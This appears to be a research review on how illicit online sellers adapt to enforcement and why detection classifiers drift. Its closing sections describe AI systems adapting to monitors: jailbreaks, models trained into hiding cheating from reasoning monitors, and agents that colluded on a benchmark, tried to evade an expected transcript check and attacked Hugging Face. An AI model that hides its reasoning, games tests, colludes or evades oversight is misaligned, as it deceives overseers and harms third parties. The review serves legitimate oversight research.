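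The merchants could have recovered without learning to evade the classifier. Twitter had run it on existing accounts, and Thomas and colleagues were still working with the company to add it to the sign-up process. The crackdown destroyed a stockpile that had taken months to build, but the merchants could still create accounts much as before.

The merchants had also adapted little before the crackdown, when they were under little pressure. A classifier trained on a few purchases from one merchant could often recognise that merchant's accounts for months. When merchants did change their methods, several did so at about the same time, perhaps because they used the same software or resold each other's accounts.

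Making accounts harder to create may have a longer-lasting effect than suspending them. A phone-verified Facebook account cost between $0.45 and $1.50, compared with $0.10 for an unverified one, because the merchant needed a SIM card. Google (2015) later reported that it had raised the black-market price of its own accounts by 30–40% by studying what merchants needed for bulk registration. These are asking prices, so they do not show how many fewer accounts spammers bought.

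### Cutting off payment

A bank is much harder to replace than a domain or an account. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) studied 25 online pharmacy businesses and 15 sellers of counterfeit software over two years. Each needed a merchant account to accept cards. Few banks would provide one, and finding another bank takes weeks. Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A business that takes $1 million a month could therefore have $600,000 held by its bank, and it may lose all of it if the bank closes the account.

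The brand owner's costs are small by comparison. A test purchase for a few tens of dollars can identify the seller's bank, and the brand owner can then complain through the card network. Brand owners began doing this in earnest in late 2011. In all but a few cases, the account fell out of use within 30 days of the complaint.

McCoy and colleagues made 429 successful test purchases, which let them see where a seller's payments went after an account fell out of use. They compared 48 accounts that had received complaints with 185 that had not.

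| Next test purchase | No complaint | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints were followed by many more changes of bank but only slightly more failures. Failures were less common after a complaint among pharmacies (4 of 32 accounts, compared with 26 of 141 without a complaint) but more common among software sellers (6 of 16, compared with 8 of 44). These numbers are small, and brand owners chose whom to complain about, so the accounts without complaints are an imperfect control group.

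There is other evidence that the software trade was in serious trouble. One business told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum user wrote that all such businesses had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to a software manufacturer that pursued every seller and every new account. But one of the four banks that had handled most of the sellers' payments collapsed at about the same time, in an unrelated banking crisis, so the manufacturer's complaints were not the only cause.

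The pharmacies adapted more successfully. In 2010, they or their payment processors correctly described close to 90% of transactions to the card network as pharmacy sales. Visa tightened its rules on such sales in 2011. Almost half of the transactions had a false description over the last eight months of the study, and closer to 70% did in the last two. The mix of pharmacies in the sample changed somewhat, but this is some of the best before-and-after evidence of evasion because the researchers measured the same behaviour throughout.

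Other responses could help pharmacies avoid enforcement but lost them some sales, as in the payoff model. Some pharmacies demanded identity documents to keep out investigators, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were being completed. Others replaced brand-name drugs with generics so that the brand owner would have no grounds for complaint, though buyers might not recognise the name.

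### What a seller has to replace

| Action | What the seller must replace | Time needed | Cost to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label on a search result | A doorway page | About a day to rank a new one | Low |
| Domain seizure | A domain | 7 to 15 days on average, sometimes one day | A few dollars |
| Mass account suspension | A stock of accounts | Partial recovery in two weeks | About four cents an account |
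| Closing a merchant account | A bank | Weeks | Held-back revenue, sometimes over $1 million |

These times are not strictly comparable, because the 7 and 15 days are averages for the shops that came back, while the weeks needed to find a bank are a general estimate. A closed Facebook group would probably rank among the easiest losses in the table to replace, as the reopened Indonesian parrot groups suggest.

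Recovery also depends on how well the seller has prepared. The counterfeit campaigns kept spare domains, and the account merchants kept stockpiles. One pharmacy business routed payments through four banks at once, which cost more but meant that losing one would not close it. Enforcers therefore gain more by targeting things that are expensive to keep in reserve. They also have to keep taking action, because a seller who has found a new bank can trade until somebody complains again.

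Enforcement can also cut sellers off from their customers. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) studied an international police operation against websites that sell attacks to knock other sites offline. Many of the seized sites came back under new domains, but all of them drew far less traffic than before. Customers who know a site by its address may never find the new one, whereas a counterfeit campaign can redirect its doorways to its new site. The police also ran decoy sites, so fear may have kept some customers away. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016), an earlier study of the same trade, found that action against payments could also limit these sellers.

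Damaging a seller's reputation could have a similar effect, depending on how buyers decide whom to trust. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) compares ways of doing this in illegal markets. Intervening in deliveries lowered market efficiency by 70%, while intervening in ratings had no effect, possibly because buyers relied on personal relationships with sellers.

### Displacement that researchers could not see

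Denmark's domain registry tightened its checks on customers' identities, which few sellers can easily replace. Kelly, in an article for the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that Danish customers had to prove their identity with a national login, while the registry assessed foreign customers by risk. DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone* reports that suspected scam shops with .dk addresses fell from 3,075 in November 2017, or 6.73% of all active .dk shops, to 475 after the checks were tightened.

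The 85% fall is far larger than any brand owners achieved by seizing domains. But the count covers only addresses ending in .dk, and sellers could have moved to other endings. More recent figures from Punktum dk, the Danish registry, show that only 7 of more than 3,500 domains on Danish blocking lists ended in .dk. The .dk domain has stayed unusually free of harmful sites, but Danes can still reach such sites at other addresses. The figures do not show whether the shops that disappeared in 2018 closed or moved.

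Researchers have occasionally observed spammers moving from one country's domains to another's after registration rules tightened. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that spammers, many of them advertising illegal pharmacies, had been registering China's .cn domains in bulk. In late 2009 China began to require paper applications with a copy of the applicant's identification. eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules* reported that by August 2010, a third of the different domains in spam were Russian .ru domains. Russia had introduced a similar identity requirement in April 2010, so either spammers could satisfy it easily or registrars did not enforce it strictly.

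The security firm behind that figure could see the move because it collected spam regardless of the address it contained. The other studies were narrower. Wang, Der and colleagues watched only Google, SIDN scanned only .nl, and Thomas and colleagues bought only Twitter accounts. Sellers also have more places to go now than they did in 2014. A counterfeiter who loses his search ranking can advertise through an influencer and take orders on a marketplace, and a researcher who monitored only search results would conclude that he had quit.

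## Classifiers tested on later data

When sellers change their listings, a platform's classifier should start to miss more of them. Researchers can measure how fast this happens by training a classifier on listings from one period and testing it on listings from a later one. Hardly anyone seems to have run this test for wildlife, drugs or counterfeits. Computer security researchers have run many similar tests, and their results give a rough idea of how quickly a classifier goes out of date and what restores its accuracy.

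### Scores from a single period

Papers on classifiers for illegal goods usually report one score from one period. In *Automatic detection of potentially illegal online sales of elephant ivory* (Hernandez-Castro and Roberts, 2015), two law enforcement experts sorted items in the antiques section of eBay's British site over eight weeks, and the classifier matched their verdicts in close to 93% of cases. It used only the listings' metadata, not their descriptions or photographs, so a code word in a description could not have affected it. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the items were ivory. If 7% had been, a program that never flagged anything would also have been right 93% of the time.

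Barbosa, Gondhali and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Effective LLM-based Approach to Identify Wildlife Trafficking in Online Marketplaces*, had the language model GPT-4 label a small sample of adverts, then trained much cheaper classifiers on those labels. They reported F1, a score that combines precision with recall (the share of relevant items that the classifier catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

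The classifiers scored between 0.77 and 0.94 on three tasks: finding shark products, leather from endangered animals, and animal products in general. On the general task, the text classifier had a precision of 84% and missed 21% of the relevant adverts. Experts labelled about 500 adverts per task for these tests, but for the general task they recorded only whether the goods came from an animal, not whether the sale was illegal. The largest collection, almost 700,000 adverts from 33 sites, covered a single month, which is too short to show much drift.

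Photographs are harder to classify. Tamosiunas, Mozzon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated identification of ivory carvings using machine learning*, trained a model to tell ivory from bone and similar materials, and tested it on 131 pictures from Wikimedia Commons. Its AUC was 0.81, meaning it would rank a random ivory object above a random bone one 81% of the time (chance would give 50%). The model could also return "uncertain", and it classified 81% of the remaining pictures correctly. Tamosiunas and colleagues call this a proof of concept and estimate that a working system would need more than 10,000 images from marketplaces, where sellers' photographs are often badly lit and sometimes deliberately misleading.

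Only one of these projects tested something close to a change of vocabulary. Song, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation*, built JEDIS, which judges whether a word refers to a drug mainly from the rest of the sentence. They took sentences containing any of 46 unambiguous drug names, hid the names and trained a model to recognise the gaps where a drug name belonged. A second component examines the word itself. They tested JEDIS on 1,000 sentences from drug-related Reddit forums and 1,000 from the forum of Silk Road, a defunct drug market, excluding every sentence that contained one of the 46 names.

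JEDIS scored an F1 of 0.64 on the Reddit sentences and 0.63 on the Silk Road ones, compared with 0.37 and 0.46 for the best method based on a word list. It missed 38% and 31% of the drug words, while the word-list methods missed at least 74% and 59%. Context therefore helps a great deal with words that aren't on a list. But the test sentences came from the same forums as the training text (2008–2017 for Reddit and 2011–2013 for Silk Road), and the test did not separate earlier posts from later ones. Forum members also write in full sentences, whereas a listing may have only a few words.

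*Detection of Illicit Content on Online Marketplaces using Large Language Models* (Tran, Nguyen and Wilson, 2026) also used a random split of 4,178 texts from dark-web sites. Its summary of 17 earlier studies gives one result for each and does not mention when the test data were collected. Published time-split tests of classifiers for wildlife, drug or counterfeit listings seem to be missing, or at least hard to find.

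The nearest equivalent is the failure of BrandCounter, the Dutch domain registry's detector, after the mass takedowns. However, the registry had no comparable sample of shops from before the takedowns.

### Why random splits flatter a classifier

Researchers usually shuffle their labelled items, train a classifier on perhaps 80% of them and test it on the rest. In a time-split test, they train on earlier items and test on later ones. This is closer to a platform's position, because a platform can train only on past listings.

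Suppose a marketplace labels 100 illegal listings a month for a year, and from July half of them use a new disguise. The classifier catches 95% of listings in a style that appeared in its training data and 35% of those in a style that did not. If the year's listings are split at random into training and test sets, both styles appear in the training data, and the classifier catches 95% of the test listings. If it is trained on the listings from January to June instead, it catches only 65% of those from July to December, the same share a platform would have caught if it had started using the classifier in July.

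Near-copies cause a similar problem. When drug advertisers post many comments from one template, a random split puts some of them in the training data and others in the test data, and the classifier can score well just by memorizing the template.

The size of the gap varies between fields. *SEROA* (2026) covers classifiers that identify the service behind encrypted network traffic, and *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) covers one that predicts engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums. Users had no obvious reason to evade either. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) sorts malicious Android apps by type, and *DRIFT* (2026) examines detectors of the web domains that malware generates automatically. The people behind malware want to avoid detection, but they also change their programs for other reasons.

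| Study | Result | Likely kind of drift |
|---|---|---|
| *SEROA* | F1 above 90% with a random split, about 75% with a time split | Natural |
| *From Competition to Collaboration* | AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks | Natural |
| *Better Call Graphs* | Average accuracy 75% with a random split, 56% with a time split | Mixed |
| *DRIFT* | Miss rate rose sharply with the gap between training and test years | Mixed, probably largely adversarial |

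The forum classifier was performing worse than chance by the end of the year, although nobody was trying to fool it. A platform therefore can't conclude that sellers are evading its classifier just because the classifier is getting worse. Retraining the forum classifier every quarter kept its performance much steadier.

### What a time-split test can miss

A single time split can also mislead. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) points out that a test on one later period cannot show whether performance declines over time, since that period may be harder. Researchers need several training periods and several test periods for each. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) calls the problem "temporal luck". Its average scores for two Android malware detectors differed by only 0.02, but one detector's score had a standard deviation of 0.10 across choices of period.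 A researcher who tried only one period could easily have picked the detector that was worse on average.

The labels also have to mean the same thing throughout. *Building for Tomorrow* (2022) controls for this by using datasets collected and labelled in a uniform way over many years. That would be difficult for wildlife listings, because the law changes. Britain's near-total ban on ivory sales took effect in June 2022, so an antique carving that was legal to sell in 2021 might be illegal in 2023, even with the same photograph and description. A classifier trained on the older labels would then make more mistakes even if no seller had changed anything.

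A more basic limitation for studying evasion is that researchers usually run these tests on classifiers no platform has used, so sellers or attackers have had no chance to respond to them. The later data may reflect adaptation to detectors in use at the time, but not to the one being tested. Measuring adaptation to that classifier requires an adaptive test, in which the adversary can change its behaviour after learning about the classifier. A classifier in daily use, which sellers can probe, might lose accuracy faster than any time-split test suggests.

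### Jailbreaks from 2023

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors of jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules. The researchers assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dating from February to December 2023. They trained one detector on the first month's data and never updated it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

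They then tried retraining the detector every week. One version added human labels for all the previous weeks' prompts to the training data, which would be far too expensive in practice. In the other, the detector labelled each week's new prompts itself and was then retrained on those labels as if they were correct. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period. Both retrained detectors missed only 0.3%, so human labels after the first month made no measurable difference compared with the detector's own.

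The drift in this test was partly adversarial, because people looked for new jailbreaks as developers trained their chatbots to resist known ones. But Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers either did not know about the detector or did not adapt to it. The rise to 5.5% may therefore be much smaller than it would be for a detector that blocked people who could try again.

The data also made detection fairly easy. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were simulated by drawing ten a day from 76 prompts on a website where users voted for the ones that worked, with popular and fast-rising prompts more likely to be drawn. Much of the measured drift was therefore a change in which of these prompts were popular, and a prompt that appeared one week was likely to reappear the next, after the detector had trained on it. Sellers who rewrote each listing from scratch would give a detector less to learn from.

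### When a detector labels its own training data

Self-labelling works only if the classifier labels most of the new items correctly. Suppose sellers adopt a disguise and the classifier flags 90 of the first 100 listings that use it. Retraining on its own labels will probably help it flag the rest. If it flags only ten, the other 90 enter the training data as examples of legal listings, and the next version may be even less likely to flag the disguise.

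The results of self-labelling therefore depend on the detector's initial training. When Piet and colleagues gave the detector one week of human labels instead of a month, self-labelling did worse than leaving the detector unchanged, with both compared at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Share of jailbreaks caught, starting from one week of human labels | Retrained weekly | Retrained monthly | Retrained every two months |
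|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Self-labels | 97.5% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| No retraining | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

At a stricter false positive rate of 0.3%, weekly self-labelling did beat the fixed detector, by 97.3% to 95.5%, but the advantage disappeared with retraining every two months. Piet and colleagues ran each of these variations only once, so differences of a percentage point may be chance, though the difference between self-labelling and human labels is more consistent.

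Attempts to save money also weakened self-labelling. When the detector retrained on only the half of the prompts it was least confident about, the share of jailbreaks it caught fell from 99.8% to 97.8%. These prompts are the most likely to show drift, but the detector is also most likely to label them wrongly.

Abrupt changes are more dangerous. Piet and colleagues tested their self-labelling detector on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were missing from its training data. It caught only 10% of the successful prompts of one kind and 14% of the other. If such prompts had arrived in large numbers, the detector would have labelled most of them harmless and added them to its training data.

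For cases like this, they built a separate system that checks what a prompt does. It replaces the harmful request in a suspected jailbreak with ten other requests that the chatbot would normally refuse, and flags the prompt if the chatbot gives enough different kinds of harmful answer. This system caught 51% and 79% of the same successful machine-generated prompts, and its performance on the main dataset did not decline over time. It was less accurate than the self-labelling detector on familiar jailbreaks, missing 4.1% of the successful ones at a false positive rate of 1%.

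The equivalent for a marketplace is a test purchase. Buying from every listing would be too slow and expensive, but a platform could use a small sample of purchases to correct its labels.

### What labelling delay does

With human labels, the jailbreak detector did almost as well when retrained every two months as when retrained every week. This suggests that late labels do little harm if they are correct and the drift is slow. The evidence is indirect, because Piet and colleagues varied how often they retrained the detector, not how long people took to supply labels.

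Delay costs more when sellers change quickly. Suppose they switch to a new disguise every *T* days, and the platform needs *L* days to label examples and retrain, where *L* is no longer than *T*. If the classifier catches a share *a* of the listings before retraining and *b* afterwards, and sellers post at a steady rate, then

average share caught = *b* − (*b* − *a*) · *L*/*T*.

With *a* at 35%, *b* at 95% and a new disguise every 60 days, the platform catches an average of 88% of listings if the delay is a week and 65% if it is 30 days. If the delay is as long as the life of a disguise, the platform never catches more than 35%, however well its retrained classifier recognises listings with old disguises. Sellers who post heavily as soon as they have a new disguise would lower these averages.

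Some security researchers build the retraining delay into their tests. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) assumed that retraining takes time, so they skipped the month after the training period and used programs from the month after that. Without such a gap, a time-split test can still give a detector more recent training data than it would have had in practice.

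### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

A classifier can raise many more false alarms on later data even when its AUC stays high. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a standard malware classifier on three months of Windows programs and tested it on the next eleven. Its AUC never fell below 0.9986, so it still ranked nearly all malicious programs above nearly all harmless ones. But a threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless programs flagged 0.35% of them in one month and 0.62% in another.

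On the marketplace in the earlier examples, with 999,000 legal listings, that would raise false alarms from 999 to about 6,194. If the classifier still caught 950 of the 1,000 illegal listings, its precision would fall from 49% to 13%. AUC barely reflects this because it measures ranking across all thresholds, while reviewers have to check every listing above a single threshold.

Canale did not separate natural from adversarial drift. Natural drift probably caused the extra false alarms, since the makers of harmless programs mostly have no reason to evade a malware detector. The cause of the misses is less clear. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total, and the classifier caught between 70% and 96% of it, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from known families. Some malware authors may have written new families to avoid detection, but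 others may have been new to the business. Monthly retraining kept the overall share of malware caught between 96% and 99.5%.

Another of Canale's experiments involved no attempt at evasion. A different type of malware classifier flagged 29.9% of harmless programs built with software tools missing from its training data, compared with 0.09% of those built with familiar tools. It had apparently learned to recognise the tools rather than the malware. A wildlife classifier could make the same kind of mistake if, for example, all the legal carvings in its training data came from a few dealers with similar photographs.

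### Retraining and hardening repair different failures

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured drift and deliberate evasion separately. They trained seven types of Android malware detector and followed their performance over three years. The detectors' average F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, was about 80 in the first month but only 27 over the full three years. The researchers also attacked the detectors with a program that had learned to modify malicious apps so they would pass as harmless.

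They compared monthly retraining with adversarial training. The retraining used 400 newly labelled apps each month, chosen because the detector was unsure about them. In adversarial training, the defender generates evasive examples and adds them to the training data with the correct label.

| How the detector was maintained | Average F1 over three years | Simulated attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
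| Never updated | 26.7 | 93.9% |
| Monthly retraining on new apps | 49.8 | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training at the start | 29.5 | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training at the start, then monthly retraining on new apps | 47.9 | 20.6% |
| Adversarial training at the start, then monthly retraining on new apps and new evasive examples | 49.0 | 0.8% |

Retraining on fresh data nearly doubled the F1 score but gave little protection against the simulated attacker. Adversarial training, which did little to help with ordinary change over time, stopped almost all of the attacks. Monthly retraining removed some of that protection unless the defender kept generating new evasive examples.

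The attack column measures only adversarial change, but the F1 column measures a mix of natural and adversarial change. As McFadden and colleagues note, drift in malware is "at least in part, intrinsically intertwined with the objective of evasion", because malware authors adapt to the detectors in use. A detector can learn about past evasion from fresh data, and adversarial training prepares it for evasion that the defender can imagine.

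The 0.8% is also a best case, because the simulated attacker learned its methods at the beginning and did not learn from the detector's updates. In a separate experiment, McFadden and colleagues doubled the set of changes available to an attacker with full access to the detector, without repeating the adversarial training. The attacker's success rate rose from about 9% to 91%.

A marketplace could apply both remedies by labelling recent listings and by generating plausible rewordings of known illegal ones. The generated examples would have to resemble the rewordings sellers use, and they would not help against hidden links.

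### Signs of drift before the labels arrive

Labels take time to obtain, so platforms would like to detect drift without them. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), on moderating online comments, ranks the words in each four-month block of comments and calculates how closely the rankings agree. *SEROA* compares the distribution of each measured feature in the training data and in later data. Such measures can show that the material as a whole is changing, which is useful for detecting natural drift.

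Tests that look for changes across all listings are much less useful for spotting evasion when violations are rare. If 1,000 of a site's million listings were illegal and the sellers reworded them all overnight, 99.9% of the site's listings would be unchanged, and the overall effect would be far smaller than that of seasonal changes such as Christmas.

Canale recommends watching the share of items that score above the threshold instead of the AUC. Doing so would have revealed the surge in false alarms among harmless programs. But in the earlier marketplace example, the number of alerts hardly changed when sellers adapted. A stable alert rate is therefore reasonable evidence that innocent listings have not changed much, but very weak evidence that illegal listings haven't.

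The classifier's scores for confirmed violations are more informative. Piet and colleagues plotted the lowest score that their fixed detector gave to any jailbreak each day, averaged over four weeks, and found that it declined slowly. A platform cannot do exactly this, because it does not know about the violations it misses. It can still check whether the scores of the illegal listings it catches are moving closer to the threshold, which would suggest that others already score below it. This check would not detect sellers who switch directly to a disguise the classifier does not recognise.

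Platforms could also use a drift detector, which looks for individual items unlike anything in the training data. One method Yang and colleagues describe gives each new item a *p*-value for each class, equal to the share of the class's known members that fit the class no better than the new item does. A listing with a *p*-value of 0.01 for "legal" and 0.02 for "illegal" resembles neither, so a person should look at it. Reviewers have limited time, and Yang and colleagues assumed in most of their experiments that people could inspect only the 500 most unusual programs.

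This method works better on unfamiliar disguises than on good imitations of legal listings. A counterfeit listed with a generic photograph has a high *p*-value for "legal", so it would never reach the reviewer. Drift detectors are also learned models, and Yang and colleagues studied attacks meant to fool the classifier and the drift detector together.

None of these signs reliably separates natural from adversarial drift. A platform could tell them apart better by training two classifiers on the same data but with different features, using only one to remove listings, and having people label a sample of what each flags. Ordinary change might harm either classifier, but if the one in use began to miss many violations that the unused one still caught, sellers would probably be adapting to enforcement. The Dutch registry built its second detector too late to see when such a gap opened.

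## Experiments and incidents in which monitored AI systems adapted

The Dutch domain registry built a second detector that used different features, and only then learned that shops had escaped the first. AI developers can make this kind of comparison deliberately, for example by having a monitor read a model's written reasoning and then checking the monitor's verdicts against the code the model submitted. In some cases they have studied since 2025, training favoured behaviour that the monitor missed. In others, a model reasoned during a task about how to get past a check, or human users looked for gaps.

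### How a penalty can reward hiding

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some tasks have loopholes, such as a way to make a program's tests pass without fixing the program, and a model that exploits one gets a high score for cheating. An obvious remedy is to have a monitor read the model's reasoning and deduct points when it finds a plan to cheat.

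The model loses points for what the monitor detects, which may differ from what the model does. Suppose the model gains one point for succeeding and loses one for being flagged. Honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, and cheating always succeeds. The monitor flags 90% of cheating attempts when the model writes openly about cheating, 10% when it doesn't, and no honest attempts. On average, honest work then earns 0.3 points, open cheating 0.1 and silent cheating 0.9.

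Suppose, as a crude simplification, that each round of training multiplies each behaviour's share by that behaviour's average score, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 50% | 62.5% | 50% | 27% |
| Open cheating | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |
| Silent cheating | 5% | 19% | 45% | 72% |
| All cheating | 50% | 37.5% | 50% | 73% |
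| Attempts flagged | 41% | 19% | 9% | 8% |

Flags fall in every round. Cheating also falls at first, because open cheating disappears faster than silent cheating grows, but by the third round it is well above its starting level. A developer who watched only the flags would think the penalty was still working.

The same selection pressure acts on fraudsters. Real training algorithms use more complicated updates, but they also favour whatever scores best. The outcome depends on the 5% of silent cheating at the start. Without it, the same penalty would have made the model steadily more honest, since training can't reinforce behaviour the model never tries.

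### OpenAI's penalty on written reasoning

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested such a penalty in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They were training a reasoning model on programming tasks, and it had learned two ways to pass the tests without doing the work. An older and weaker model, GPT-4o, served as the monitor and caught 95% of these cheats when it could read the model's reasoning, but 60% when it could read only the actions and outputs. At that stage, the model often wrote plainly in its reasoning that it was going to cheat.

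Baker and colleagues then trained the model with a reward that depended partly on the monitor's verdict on its reasoning. After a little of this training, the model cheated less and solved more tasks properly. After more, it still cheated at a significant rate but no longer wrote about its plans in a way the monitor recognised. As in the later rounds of the table, the number of flags was no longer a reliable measure of cheating.

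Selection in training caused this behavior. Nobody told the model about the monitor or asked it to hide anything. Baker and colleagues could see what had happened because they already knew the loopholes and could check whether the model's solutions used them. In an ordinary training run, a developer may not know which loopholes exist, and the monitor may be the main way of finding out.

The researchers recommended that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, even though this means giving up some improvement in behaviour, a loss they called a "monitorability tax". A single company ran the experiment on tasks with known loopholes, so it shows that a penalty can have this effect but not how often it would in other training.

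### Google's accidental penalty

Google later found a similar effect in a training run that it had not designed as an experiment. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage with the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

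Over the course of training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop in cheating-related terms, viewed alone, could have suggested that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the vocabulary count could be. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% rise in suspicious features meant 26% more shortcuts.

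| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | +310% |

The number of shortcuts the model took silently would have roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned would have fallen by only about 10%. Most of the 61% drop in telltale terms would therefore have come from the model using fewer of them when it did mention a shortcut. A monitor that looked for those terms would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. A monitor that interpreted the reasoning as a whole would have done better, but it would still have missed the silent shortcuts.

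In Google's comparison run, where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because the quoted passage gives no matching figure for the comparison run, and models often learn more shortcuts as training goes on, whether or not their reasoning is penalised.

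The cause was again selection in training. The episode matters partly because it was accidental. OpenAI applied its penalty deliberately and watched for the result, but a developer that doesn't know its grader can see the reasoning has no reason to look for such an effect. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The decline would be good evidence of improvement if it was measured by inspecting finished work, but not if it was measured only by how often the models write about cheating.

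### Measuring how much the reasoning reveals

By mid-2025, researchers at several competing laboratories were worried enough about losing this source of evidence to write a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls it a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. To know whether the opportunity is disappearing, developers need to measure how well a model's chain of thought can be monitored, ideally in the same way for every model.

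In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built 13 evaluations to test whether a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour from what it reads. In some, they change the question slightly, for instance by adding a hint, and see whether the model's answer changes. The monitor has to tell from the model's reasoning whether the hint had an effect. In others, the monitor has to work out which method the model used, or whether its answer has a property such as cheating on the task.

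The score multiplies two rates:

score = (share of positive cases the monitor catches) × (share of negative cases it correctly clears).

A monitor that catches 90% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative ones scores 0.81. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no negative cases, and one that flags nothing also scores zero because it catches no positive ones. This makes the score harder to inflate than accuracy.

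The score does not replace precision, however. If one session in 1,000 involved misbehaviour, fewer than 1% of that monitor's flags would be correct.

Guan and colleagues found that most leading models could be monitored fairly well, though far from perfectly. Monitors that read a model's reasoning did better than those that read only its actions, and longer reasoning generally revealed more. Reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not make models noticeably harder to monitor. This is consistent with the penalty experiments, because ordinary training mostly rewards results rather than penalizing the reasoning. Together, the findings suggest that penalizing the reasoning harms monitoring much more than reinforcement learning in general does.

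Model size affected how well monitors worked because a large model can solve some problems with little written reasoning. A smaller model can reach similar results by reasoning at greater length, which gives the monitor more to read. A developer could therefore get better monitoring for the same ability by choosing the smaller model, but would have to pay for more computation. Monitors also did better when Guan and colleagues asked a model follow-up questions and let the monitor read its reasoning about them.

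These results date from a year ago, and the tests can only cover behaviour that their designers thought of. Newer model designs may also behave differently. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small models from the Ouro series, which pass their data through the same layers several times and so can do more computation without writing more. The models were tested with four, six and eight of these loops. When the monitor could read only actions, the smaller model's score on one judgement task fell from 93% with four loops to 32% with eight, while the larger model's score rose from 96% to 99%. In these tests, extra unwritten computation sometimes made a model harder to monitor.

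Another measure is whether a model can control what it writes in its reasoning when asked to, since a model without this ability could not easily hide a plan there deliberately. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. Having the ability is not evidence that a model hides its reasoning, but a developer that relies on models lacking it has to check every new one.

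Training can also be used to make models easier to monitor, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes this an explicit training goal. A model then no longer gets more reward for keeping its plans out of its reasoning, provided that the measure of monitorability is hard to game.

### Agents that expected someone to read their transcripts

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents changed their behaviour in response to a check that did not exist. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use a specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test ended with hundreds of agents attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

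The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

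ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated from each other, but some discovered they could leave messages in a shared software store. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to produce the correct flag for any task within about four hours of the first message on what became the main message board.

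They could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read in the instructions that other approaches would fail, and they expected from the published paper on ExploitGym that a model would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. Although OpenAI had not switched on any such check, the agents spent days trying to get around one. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen a flag obtained by cheating, because they expected the scorer to find the evidence in its transcript, and they sometimes warned newcomers not to look at such flags.

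The agents' beliefs about the scoring therefore affected their behaviour more than the actual scoring did. The imagined check did some good by discouraging agents from submitting the flags, but it also gave them a reason to investigate the scorer and tamper with the record. They would have made the same efforts against a real check that worked as they expected, so agents can adapt to a monitor they expect before anyone builds it.

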